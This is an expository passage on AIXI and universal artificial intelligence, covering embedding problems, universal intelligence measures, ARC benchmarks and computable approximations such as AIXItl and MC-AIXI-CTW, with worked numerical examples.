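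The worst effects of a bad prior arise only in special circumstances. In ergodic Markov decision processes, the present state contains everything relevant about the past, and the agent can always get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as it gets older, its policy becomes as good as the best one, even with a bad prior. A limited view of the future or the threat of a permanent loss can prevent this.

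One remedy is to force the agent to explore, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. Its average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions it believes are very probably harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also strange, because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its present position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore meets it perfectly. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good criterion and leave open what a good one would be.

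### An agent missing from its own list of worlds

AIXI has a further problem that doesn't depend on the choice of machine, which is that its list of possible worlds leaves out any world containing an AIXI agent. The list includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), no program can settle on AIXI's exact choices, even if it can revise its answers as often as it likes. One difficulty is that the estimated values of two equally good actions can keep changing places for ever. Such a program can eventually settle on the choices of a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but that version still doesn't belong to the class of environments.

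A real machine is a physical object, and a hammer can change how it works, but in AIXI's model of the world nothing can overwrite its policy. Researchers call this the embedding problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think that the game is simulating him. AIXI could learn that its actions have no effect after a hammer blow, but it has no hypothesis in which the blow changes how it chooses them.

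If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, and neither environment is in the mixture. The convergence theorem requires the mixture to give some weight to the true environment, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, so neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

Adding the missing policy to the list of hypotheses may not help. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's beliefs change, so its best policy may change too, and the new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it may then change the first agent's best policy. The process can end only with a list that already contains the best policies of the agents who use it.

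The most direct fix is to treat actions as more data. The agent uses Solomonoff's prior on the whole sequence of actions and percepts, in place of a mixture of environments that respond to actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very simple world, where each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next percept matching the action doesn't converge to 1. This happens because the actions are too irregular for any program to generate, and the prior has to account for them as well as the percepts. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it doesn't predict its own actions.

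The result describes a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that the failure disappears in worlds without randomness if we rescale the probabilities as Solomonoff did.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, took another approach in 2015 with the reflective oracle. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about the behaviour of machines that can consult that same oracle. This could create a paradox, because a machine could query the oracle about whether it will probably print a 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering such borderline questions at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints a 1 half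 the time, and neither answer is wrong.

When both the agents and the environments on their lists can use a reflective oracle, the lists include worlds that contain agents of the same kind, so the agents have a grain of truth. A program can approach at least one reflective oracle by revising its answers, which makes the reflective version of AIXI easier to approximate than the original. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers may have undervalued this version, but they regard its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because the theory doesn't make clear how such an agent would deal with improving itself.

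Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its future actions from its past ones and improves on them one step at a time. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

### The 2025 extension to agents inside their world

Meulemans and colleagues, a group mostly at Google that includes Hutter, removed this separation in November 2025. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a universe, a single rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts and can contain other agents. The agent updates its weight for every universe twice in each step, once when it acts and once when it receives a percept, so its own action counts as evidence about the world.

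This matters most when other agents resemble it. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent is a copy of the agent, and the agent's weights give a 90 per cent probability that both make the same move. If the agent cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

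Classical game theory recommends defection here, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The disagreement is an old one between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that, treated as evidence, predicts the best outcome, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it fits predictive models, which estimate what follows an action without determining what the action caused. Their results won't persuade someone who thinks it is a mistake to treat one's own choice as evidence.

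They do show that the belief in similarity need not be an extra assumption. A universe that contains two copies of one agent has a shorter program than one that contains two unrelated agents, because the program has to describe the agent only once. An agent whose prior favours short programs therefore expects agents to resemble each other to some degree.

To give their agent a grain of truth, they extend the reflective oracle to universes and prove that a new kind of predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor. Agents that use it can predict each other consistently without endlessly adding to their lists. The agents converge towards a state in which each one's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself.

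This solves the problem of the missing hypothesis, but some of the earlier difficulties remain. Predictions converge on the data that the agents actually generate, so a belief about an untried action can apparently still be wrong for ever. When the exact version of the agent plans, it also replaces its prediction of its own actions with the policy it is considering. It therefore still assumes that it will carry out whatever plan it makes, even though the hammer could prevent it from doing so.

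In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical theory, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the universe's computation. This seems to capture every aspect of being a physical object, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### AIXI as a relative standard

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of reference machine, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. The dependence is so strong that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one on some reference machine for as long as the agent follows it. Calling a system "close to AIXI" is therefore uninformative unless the reference machine is specified.

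Researchers have looked for a natural machine without success. Markus Müller ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters in both directions with some trusted machine. That would exclude the machine with the mask, whose interpreter is as long as the agent's lifetime. But someone would still have to choose the trusted machine, and the rule wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine when π is a simple policy, because both interpreters are then short.

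Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as developers can collect. This should work against odd machines that make false predictions about what the agent sees. It helps less against the dogmatic prior, because ν and ξ agree about everything that happens while the agent follows π. The data would have to include the forbidden action, in a form that the agent treats as its own experience. A single record of somebody pulling arm b and collecting a reward would then be enough to rule out ν.

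Despite these results, AIXI is still a standard in a relative sense. Once we fix the machine and the discount, AIXI achieves the highest expected reward that any agent can achieve under that prior. Genewein and colleagues therefore defend AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. They add that a fair comparison with a trained network would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system could do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but they argue that AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set widens towards all computable tasks.

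## The universal intelligence measure and the tests used in its place

AIXI gets the highest expected reward under a fixed weighting of environments. The same weighting can give any other agent a score, which Legg and Hutter proposed as a definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the formula to an ordering of agents that Hutter had already worked out for AIXI, and draws on psychology to argue for calling the result "intelligence".

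### From definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, who wrote another well-known set of tests, stressed acting purposefully and dealing effectively with one's environment. Most of the definitions describe someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they don't fully know and have to learn about. Legg and Hutter summarize them by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out reasoning, planning and memory because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has.

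To formalize this definition, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell any agent its goal. They reward every agent for the right behaviour, as we do with a dog because we can't explain a task to it in words. For the "wide range" of environments, they took all computable ones.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another spends 80 steps exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer is ahead, by about 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent looks. A discount factor of 0.95, for example, gives a horizon of about 20 steps, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed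 1, so that the weighting of early and late rewards is built into each environment.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every such environment μ

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The reference machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so the weights sum to at most 1 and every score lies between 0 and 1.

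Suppose that there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, and that each agent gets either all the available reward or none.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 8 | 0.0039 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.066** |

Agent B masters two environments and agent A only one, but A scores almost four times as much. An agent that collected 27 per cent of the reward in X and nothing elsewhere would score slightly higher than B. Simple environments dominate the score, and Z has little effect on it.

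The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well in. An environment could have rules too intricate to predict and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### How agents rank

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Υ because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^−1000 to the score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the average reward following each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest average.

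That basic learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't record its last action. An agent that also remembers its recent past succeeds. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the resting reward. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, so looking two steps ahead raises the score again. AIXI by construction has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. Much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, so they allow that some learning algorithms might outscore us.

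These rankings come from argument, since K is incomputable and nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter call Υ a definition, not a practical test, and defend the distinction by comparing it to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, which no finite set of checks can establish. If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all, and intelligence tests have the same weakness.

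### A version that runs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Finding each environment's complexity by search would have been infeasible. The C-Test, an earlier set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by complexity, needed more than two trillion program runs to grade a single program of 15 symbols. Legg and Veness instead generated environment programs at random. Short programs then come up more often, as with the coin tosses behind Solomonoff's prior, so the weights don't have to be calculated. The agent's score is its average result over the sample.

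Legg and Veness used BF as the reference machine. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. They added a ninth symbol, which writes a random value. At each turn the program reads the agent's past actions and prints a reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and an observation. Some programs never stop, so the test discards any that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a turn; about 90 per cent stay within the limit. Legg and Veness also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

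They compared six kinds of agent:

- Random, which ignores everything;
- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations;
- Q(0), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a value for each action in each situation;
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions;
- HLQ(λ), which sets its own learning rate;
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

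In trials of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in that order. In shorter trials the learning agents all scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its richer model takes longer to learn. More computation for planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but letting its predictions depend on more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of about eight. The results were qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20.

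This evidence is encouraging but limited. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected, and they concede that no experiment can show an intelligence test to be correct. They had tried only one reference machine, and the choice of machine can matter a great deal, as it does for AIXI. They also looked at some of the sampled environments and found that programs of fewer than five symbols weren't interesting, and that by 30 symbols many seemed incomprehensible.

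Legg and Veness mention a worrying result for tests of this kind. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same tasks in small artificial worlds of three to nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of those worlds suits algorithms. That is probably right, but randomly generated BF programs are hardly closer to the situations people are good at.

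### Whether simple worlds deserve more weight

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski object to the weights themselves. They welcome a definition that ties intelligence to decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague to use and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Simple and complex things exist side by side, they argue, since elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies. They also ask why scientists should pick one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, instead of reporting what each one predicts.

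The last objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which keeps every hypothesis. The charge of vagueness is only partly right, because the Kolmogorov complexity K is exact once we choose a reference machine, although the choice is arbitrary.

Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments larger weights by arguing that we already count a preference for simplicity as intelligent. When an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong.

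Legg and Hutter accept that a sensible choice can end badly. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note each time the answer is yes. Any intelligent player is saying yes by the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter want to credit the choice that was most likely to succeed given what the player knew. But "most likely" depends on a prior, so they are assuming what Dominitz and Manski question.

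Dominitz and Manski themselves cite a defence of Occam's razor that avoids this circularity, from a 2025 paper by Sterkenburg. It draws on statistical learning theory and does not assume that the truth is simple. Roughly, a learner that chooses from a limited set of hypotheses needs less data before it can trust that the best-fitting one will also fit new data. This is a good reason for a learner to begin with simple hypotheses, but not for us to give simple environments more weight when we score the learner, so the objection to that weighting seems to me to stand.

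### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejected both the universal measure and the way the field was testing its systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

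Chollet argues, against Legg and Hutter, that no single scale covers all possible tasks. Human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can currently assess.

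He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. For each task in the scope, his formula multiplies the value we place on the task by the skill level required, and then by:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

It averages this ratio over the training histories that reach the required skill, weighted by their probability, and then averages the results over tasks. The three quantities in the ratio are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part of that program that the system's initial state already supplies, and experience is the part that its training data supply, counted step by step. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

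Suppose that the shortest solution is 100 bits long, the initial system accounts for 20 of them, the training data supply 30 more, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. A system that needed twice as much experience would score 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, however well it performed, because nothing would be left to generalise.

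Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it is also incomputable. Chollet mainly disagrees with them about which tasks count and whether a system should lose credit for what it already knew.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that "all computable tasks" may seem too broad. They suggest limiting the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is friendly to Chollet's definition but sceptical of it, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the one true definition.

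Since he couldn't calculate his formula, Chollet built a test in its spirit, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the exact answer for a new grid. ARC had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, and 200 of the evaluation tasks were private so that nobody could prepare for them. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. The score is the fraction of tasks solved, which is much cruder than the formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle.

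### What the field measured instead

Legg and Veness believed in 2011 that, without a more precise definition of intelligence, the search for generally intelligent machines would "lack reliable techniques for measuring progress". The field went ahead with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. They are easy to rerun and give everyone the same problems. Chollet criticizes benchmarks but calls them a major driver of progress, citing the ImageNet image recognition competition. Researchers could see that one program labelled more pictures correctly than another without agreeing on what intelligence is.

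Legg and Veness were right that such measurements would be unreliable in one respect, which is that a benchmark stops being informative as scores near the maximum. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that this has happened to many benchmarks in recent years. Researchers replace these benchmarks with harder ones, and some now use "benchmark stitching", which combines results from different benchmarks into one longer trend. These methods track progress but don't define what the progress is towards.

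Even Legg and Hutter have not used their measure as a practical standard. In their 2026 report with Genewein, they call their use of the score "not literal". They describe AGI as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at roughly the median human level, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Systems also beat the first version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI, by using large amounts of computation, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then released a second version. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which people find easy. The competition limited how much computation an entry could use, so this figure doesn't show what the largest commercial models could do. *The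 ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by acting. This brings the test closer to Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence, since they had criticised the C-Test for making the test-taker a passive observer. But unlike their measure, it weights all games equally and uses human performance as the standard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines efficiency as the number of actions a player needs to solve a new game, and the benchmark is beaten when a system matches human efficiency on games it has never seen.

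The score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that never finishes the level gets nothing. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the baseline changed from the second-best human player to the median one, and the cap on a level's score rose from 1 to 1.15. ARC Prize also republished fifteen games, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

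Who ran the test also matters. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for its competition. *Schema* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization*, which both propose new agent designs, use the public games. Developers can study those in advance, so such results should be listed separately from the ones ARC Prize has verified.

| Date (2026) | System | Score verified by ARC Prize |
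|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The first two figures come from successive versions of *ARC-AGI-3*, the third from ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), *Claude Opus 5*, and the last two from ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original ARC-AGI in the same July evaluation, so the new games were still hard for a model that had solved nearly all of the old puzzles.

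A harness is the software that shows the model the game and manages what it remembers between turns. The standard harness is the same for every model, and ARC Prize treats the score achieved with it, 62.7 per cent, as the one to compare with other systems. The 99.9 per cent score was achieved with a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits the higher score but not the lower one. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

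Both figures depend on how many actions a system takes as well as how many levels it finishes, so neither is the share of games solved. A system that finished every level but took about 26 per cent more actions than the median person would also score 62.7 per cent. The score does not penalise a model for the knowledge and training it brings to its first move, although Chollet's formula puts these in the denominator.

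## Computable versions of AIXI and what they achieved

Running something like AIXI requires giving up part of its definition. Some researchers cap the length and running time of the programs it considers. Others accept only what the machine can prove, or replace the list of all programs with a much smaller list of simple models.

### Capping length and time

The oldest method, Levin search, predates AIXI. Leonid Levin published it in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers that multiply to a given number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computing time, and stops when one of them prints a correct answer. In practice, the search runs in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so in phase 20 a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 19-bit program gets two.

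If the fastest program for the problem has ℓ bits and needs t steps, including the check, Levin search finishes within about 2^ℓ × t steps, even if nobody knows which program that is. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the input, so theoretical computer scientists, who mostly compare how fast running times grow, consider Levin search as fast as the best program.

But the factor is enormous for all but the shortest programs. If the best program takes one second, the bound is about 12 days for a 20-bit program and about 35,000 years for a 40-bit one. In his 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter writes that the factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of Levin search.

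Levin search works when a very short program can solve the problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose Swiss laboratory employed Hutter in the early 2000s, developed a version that reuses its earlier solutions. In 2004 he reported that it had learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 discs. The shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves, but a few recursive instructions can generate all of them.

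Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) applies the same idea to prediction. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, and longer programs still count for less. Very slow programs matter so little that a computer can calculate the prior to any chosen accuracy in a finite time, but the predictor loses its guarantee for data from slow sources. Calculating the prior is still slow. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2016 that no program can compute it in polynomial time, the usual minimum standard for a practical algorithm.

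Hutter's own computable agent, AIXItl, was published alongside AIXI in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. The t and l are limits on time and length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why it isn't good enough to keep AIXI's formula and drop from the mixture every environment longer than l bits or slower than t steps. The agent would still have to work through every possible future. At chess it would outdo any program that searches exhaustively within time t, but such a program plays very badly if t is a reasonable amount of time.

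AIXItl therefore chooses among whole agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action, together with a claim about how much reward it expects to get. A program could win simply by exaggerating, so AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never claim more than their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, it generates every string of a fixed length and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never exaggerates.
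2. It keeps the programs that have such proofs and are no longer than l bits.
3. At each turn it runs all of them for up to t steps. A program that hasn't answered by then gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's claimed value is always at least as high as that of any agent within the limits that has a proof of the required length. Since every claimed value is a lower bound on the agent's true value, AIXItl's true value is also at least as high as those agents' claimed values. He says, roughly, that if AI problems have a computable solution at all, this algorithm is one. The algorithm is also very short, because it needs to store little more than the three limits.

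Its cost for each decision is proportional to

2^l × t

Suppose l is 100 bits (about 12 characters of text), t is 1,000 steps, and the computer performs a billion billion steps per second. One decision then takes about 40 million years, and each extra bit of l doubles the time. The preparation in step 1 typically takes far longer, because its time is proportional to P² × 2^P for proofs of P bits, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

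Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and doesn't try to remove it. According to the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), simulating just one person's surroundings would make l so large that nobody could run the computation. Even with faster computers, AIXItl could still miss an agent that acts well but can't prove how well it is doing.

Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes agents that use a programming language in which every program eventually stops, so they are computable without a cap on program length. This is a mathematical improvement, but according to the survey, the agents have the same problem with computation time.

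### Demanding a proof

Proofs can also reduce the exponential factor. Hutter (2002) described an algorithm that runs the best program found so far while searching for proofs that another program solves the same problem within a shorter time. Its running time is at most about five times that of the fastest program with a suitable proof, plus the time needed to calculate time bounds and a constant for finding the proof. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the constant as 40 × 2^(P+1), multiplied by a term that grows as P², where P is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, that is more than 10^300 steps. The exponential term is added to the running time instead of multiplying it, but the algorithm must find the proof before it can benefit from the faster program.

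Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, applies proof search to its own code. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and the quantity it should maximise. While that program runs, another part of the machine searches for proofs. The machine rewrites its code only when it has proved that rewriting now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

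Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that doing so now is better than continuing to search. The proof has to account for the possibility that a small improvement now would prevent a bigger one later, so Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine misses any improvement that it cannot prove. For example, whether a neural network would do better with twice as many layers depends on the data and on how training goes, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. Developers train both versions and compare them. Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink worked on a programming language in which such a machine could inspect itself, but nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

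A group including researchers at the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine but does not use proofs. It uses a language model to propose changes to its own code, tests each changed version on programming tasks, and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. This is the performance-driven iteration that Nguyen describes, with a program making the changes.

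### A smaller list of worlds

Exact search over programs has worked only in tiny worlds, such as repeated games with two moves for each player. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) handled larger worlds by no longer considering all programs. Their group included Hutter and David Silver, who later led work on the Go program AlphaGo. They kept the structure of Hutter's formula but replaced its two parts, the mixture of environments and the search through futures, with algorithms that run on a workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, came top in Legg and Veness's AIQ test.

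For the mixture, they used context-tree weighting (CTW), a data compression method from the 1990s. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the last few. One such tree might have three branches:

- the last bit was 1;
- the last two bits were 1 then 0;
- the last two bits were 0 then 0.

Each branch counts the ones and zeros that have followed it and estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (ones + ½)/(total + 1). After three ones and no zeros, the estimate is 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent.

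As in Solomonoff's prior, simple trees start with more weight. A tree whose shape takes k bits to write down starts with weight 2^−k. If trees can use at most the last three bits, the one above takes five bits to write down and starts at 1/32. The tree that ignores the past takes one bit and starts at ½.

Suppose, for example, that trees can look back only one bit. There are then two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with a weight of ½. The data are a 0, which serves as the starting context, followed by 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree that ignores the past uses only the total counts, four ones and four zeros, and gives the sequence a probability of about 0.001. The other tree counts separately what comes after a 0 and what comes after a 1. Because the bits always alternate, it gives the sequence a probability of about 0.075. By Bayes' rule,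 this second tree now has 98.6 per cent of the weight. It gives a 90 per cent chance that the next bit is 1, and the mixture gives 89 per cent.

CTW can do this calculation with a much longer memory because the trees share branches. Veness and colleagues let trees look back up to 96 bits, which allows far too many trees to sum one by one, since their number has more than 10^28 digits. At each branching point, CTW averages the probability that this point's own counts give to the data with the product of the mixed probabilities from the two branches below. The result at the root equals the weighted sum over every tree. Each new bit changes only the points along one path, so an update takes at most 97 small steps.

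Veness and colleagues made two changes to turn this predictor into a model of an environment. They added the agent's actions to the history without counting them as data, so the trees use actions to make predictions but never predict the actions themselves. They also used a separate mixture for each bit of the percept, since the third bit of an observation may follow different rules from the first bit of a reward.

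### Choosing actions by simulation

AIXI plans by considering every possible future. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had recently greatly improved computer Go programs. Before each move, the agent simulates several hundred futures, using the context trees to generate a percept after each action.

The agent builds up a tree of the futures it has imagined. At a point it has visited before, it picks the action with the highest value of

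average reward so far + C × √(ln(visits to this point)/tries of this action)

where the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and C sets how much the agent explores. Suppose that C is 0.5 and the agent has visited a point 100 times. It has tried action A 80 times with an average of 0.6, and action B 20 times with an average of 0.5. A gets 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B gets 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the agent tries B next. The bonus makes sure that a few unlucky trials don't rule out a good action, but promising actions still get most of the attention.

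When a simulated future reaches a point not yet in the search tree, the agent adds it and plays random actions up to a fixed horizon. It then updates the averages along the path, restores the context trees to their real state, and starts again. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average. With unlimited simulations, it would choose the same action as Hutter's formula with the smaller mixture and the same horizon.

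Veness and colleagues proved that the trees' predictions converge when the next percept depends only on a limited stretch of the recent past, in a way that doesn't change over time. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, they argue that its average reward approaches the best possible, though they admit this argument isn't completely rigorous.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

They tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. The table shows what it needed to play eight of them nearly perfectly on a machine with eight processor cores. One unit of experience is one action and the percept that follows.

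| Task | Experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one cell in a row of four, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Find cheese in a maze where different places look alike | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger: listen, then choose between two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger: the same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
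| Find a corner of a 4 × 4 grid, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In Tiger, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door opposite the growl after hearing only one gives an average reward of −6.5, but after two growls from the same side the average is about 6.7. The agent had to learn all this from its rewards.

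The agent needed the most experience on Kuhn poker, although it is a very small game. The opponent plays so well that the agent can gain at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average. Since the agent wins or loses whole chips each round, it presumably needs a great many rounds to learn which of two actions is slightly better.

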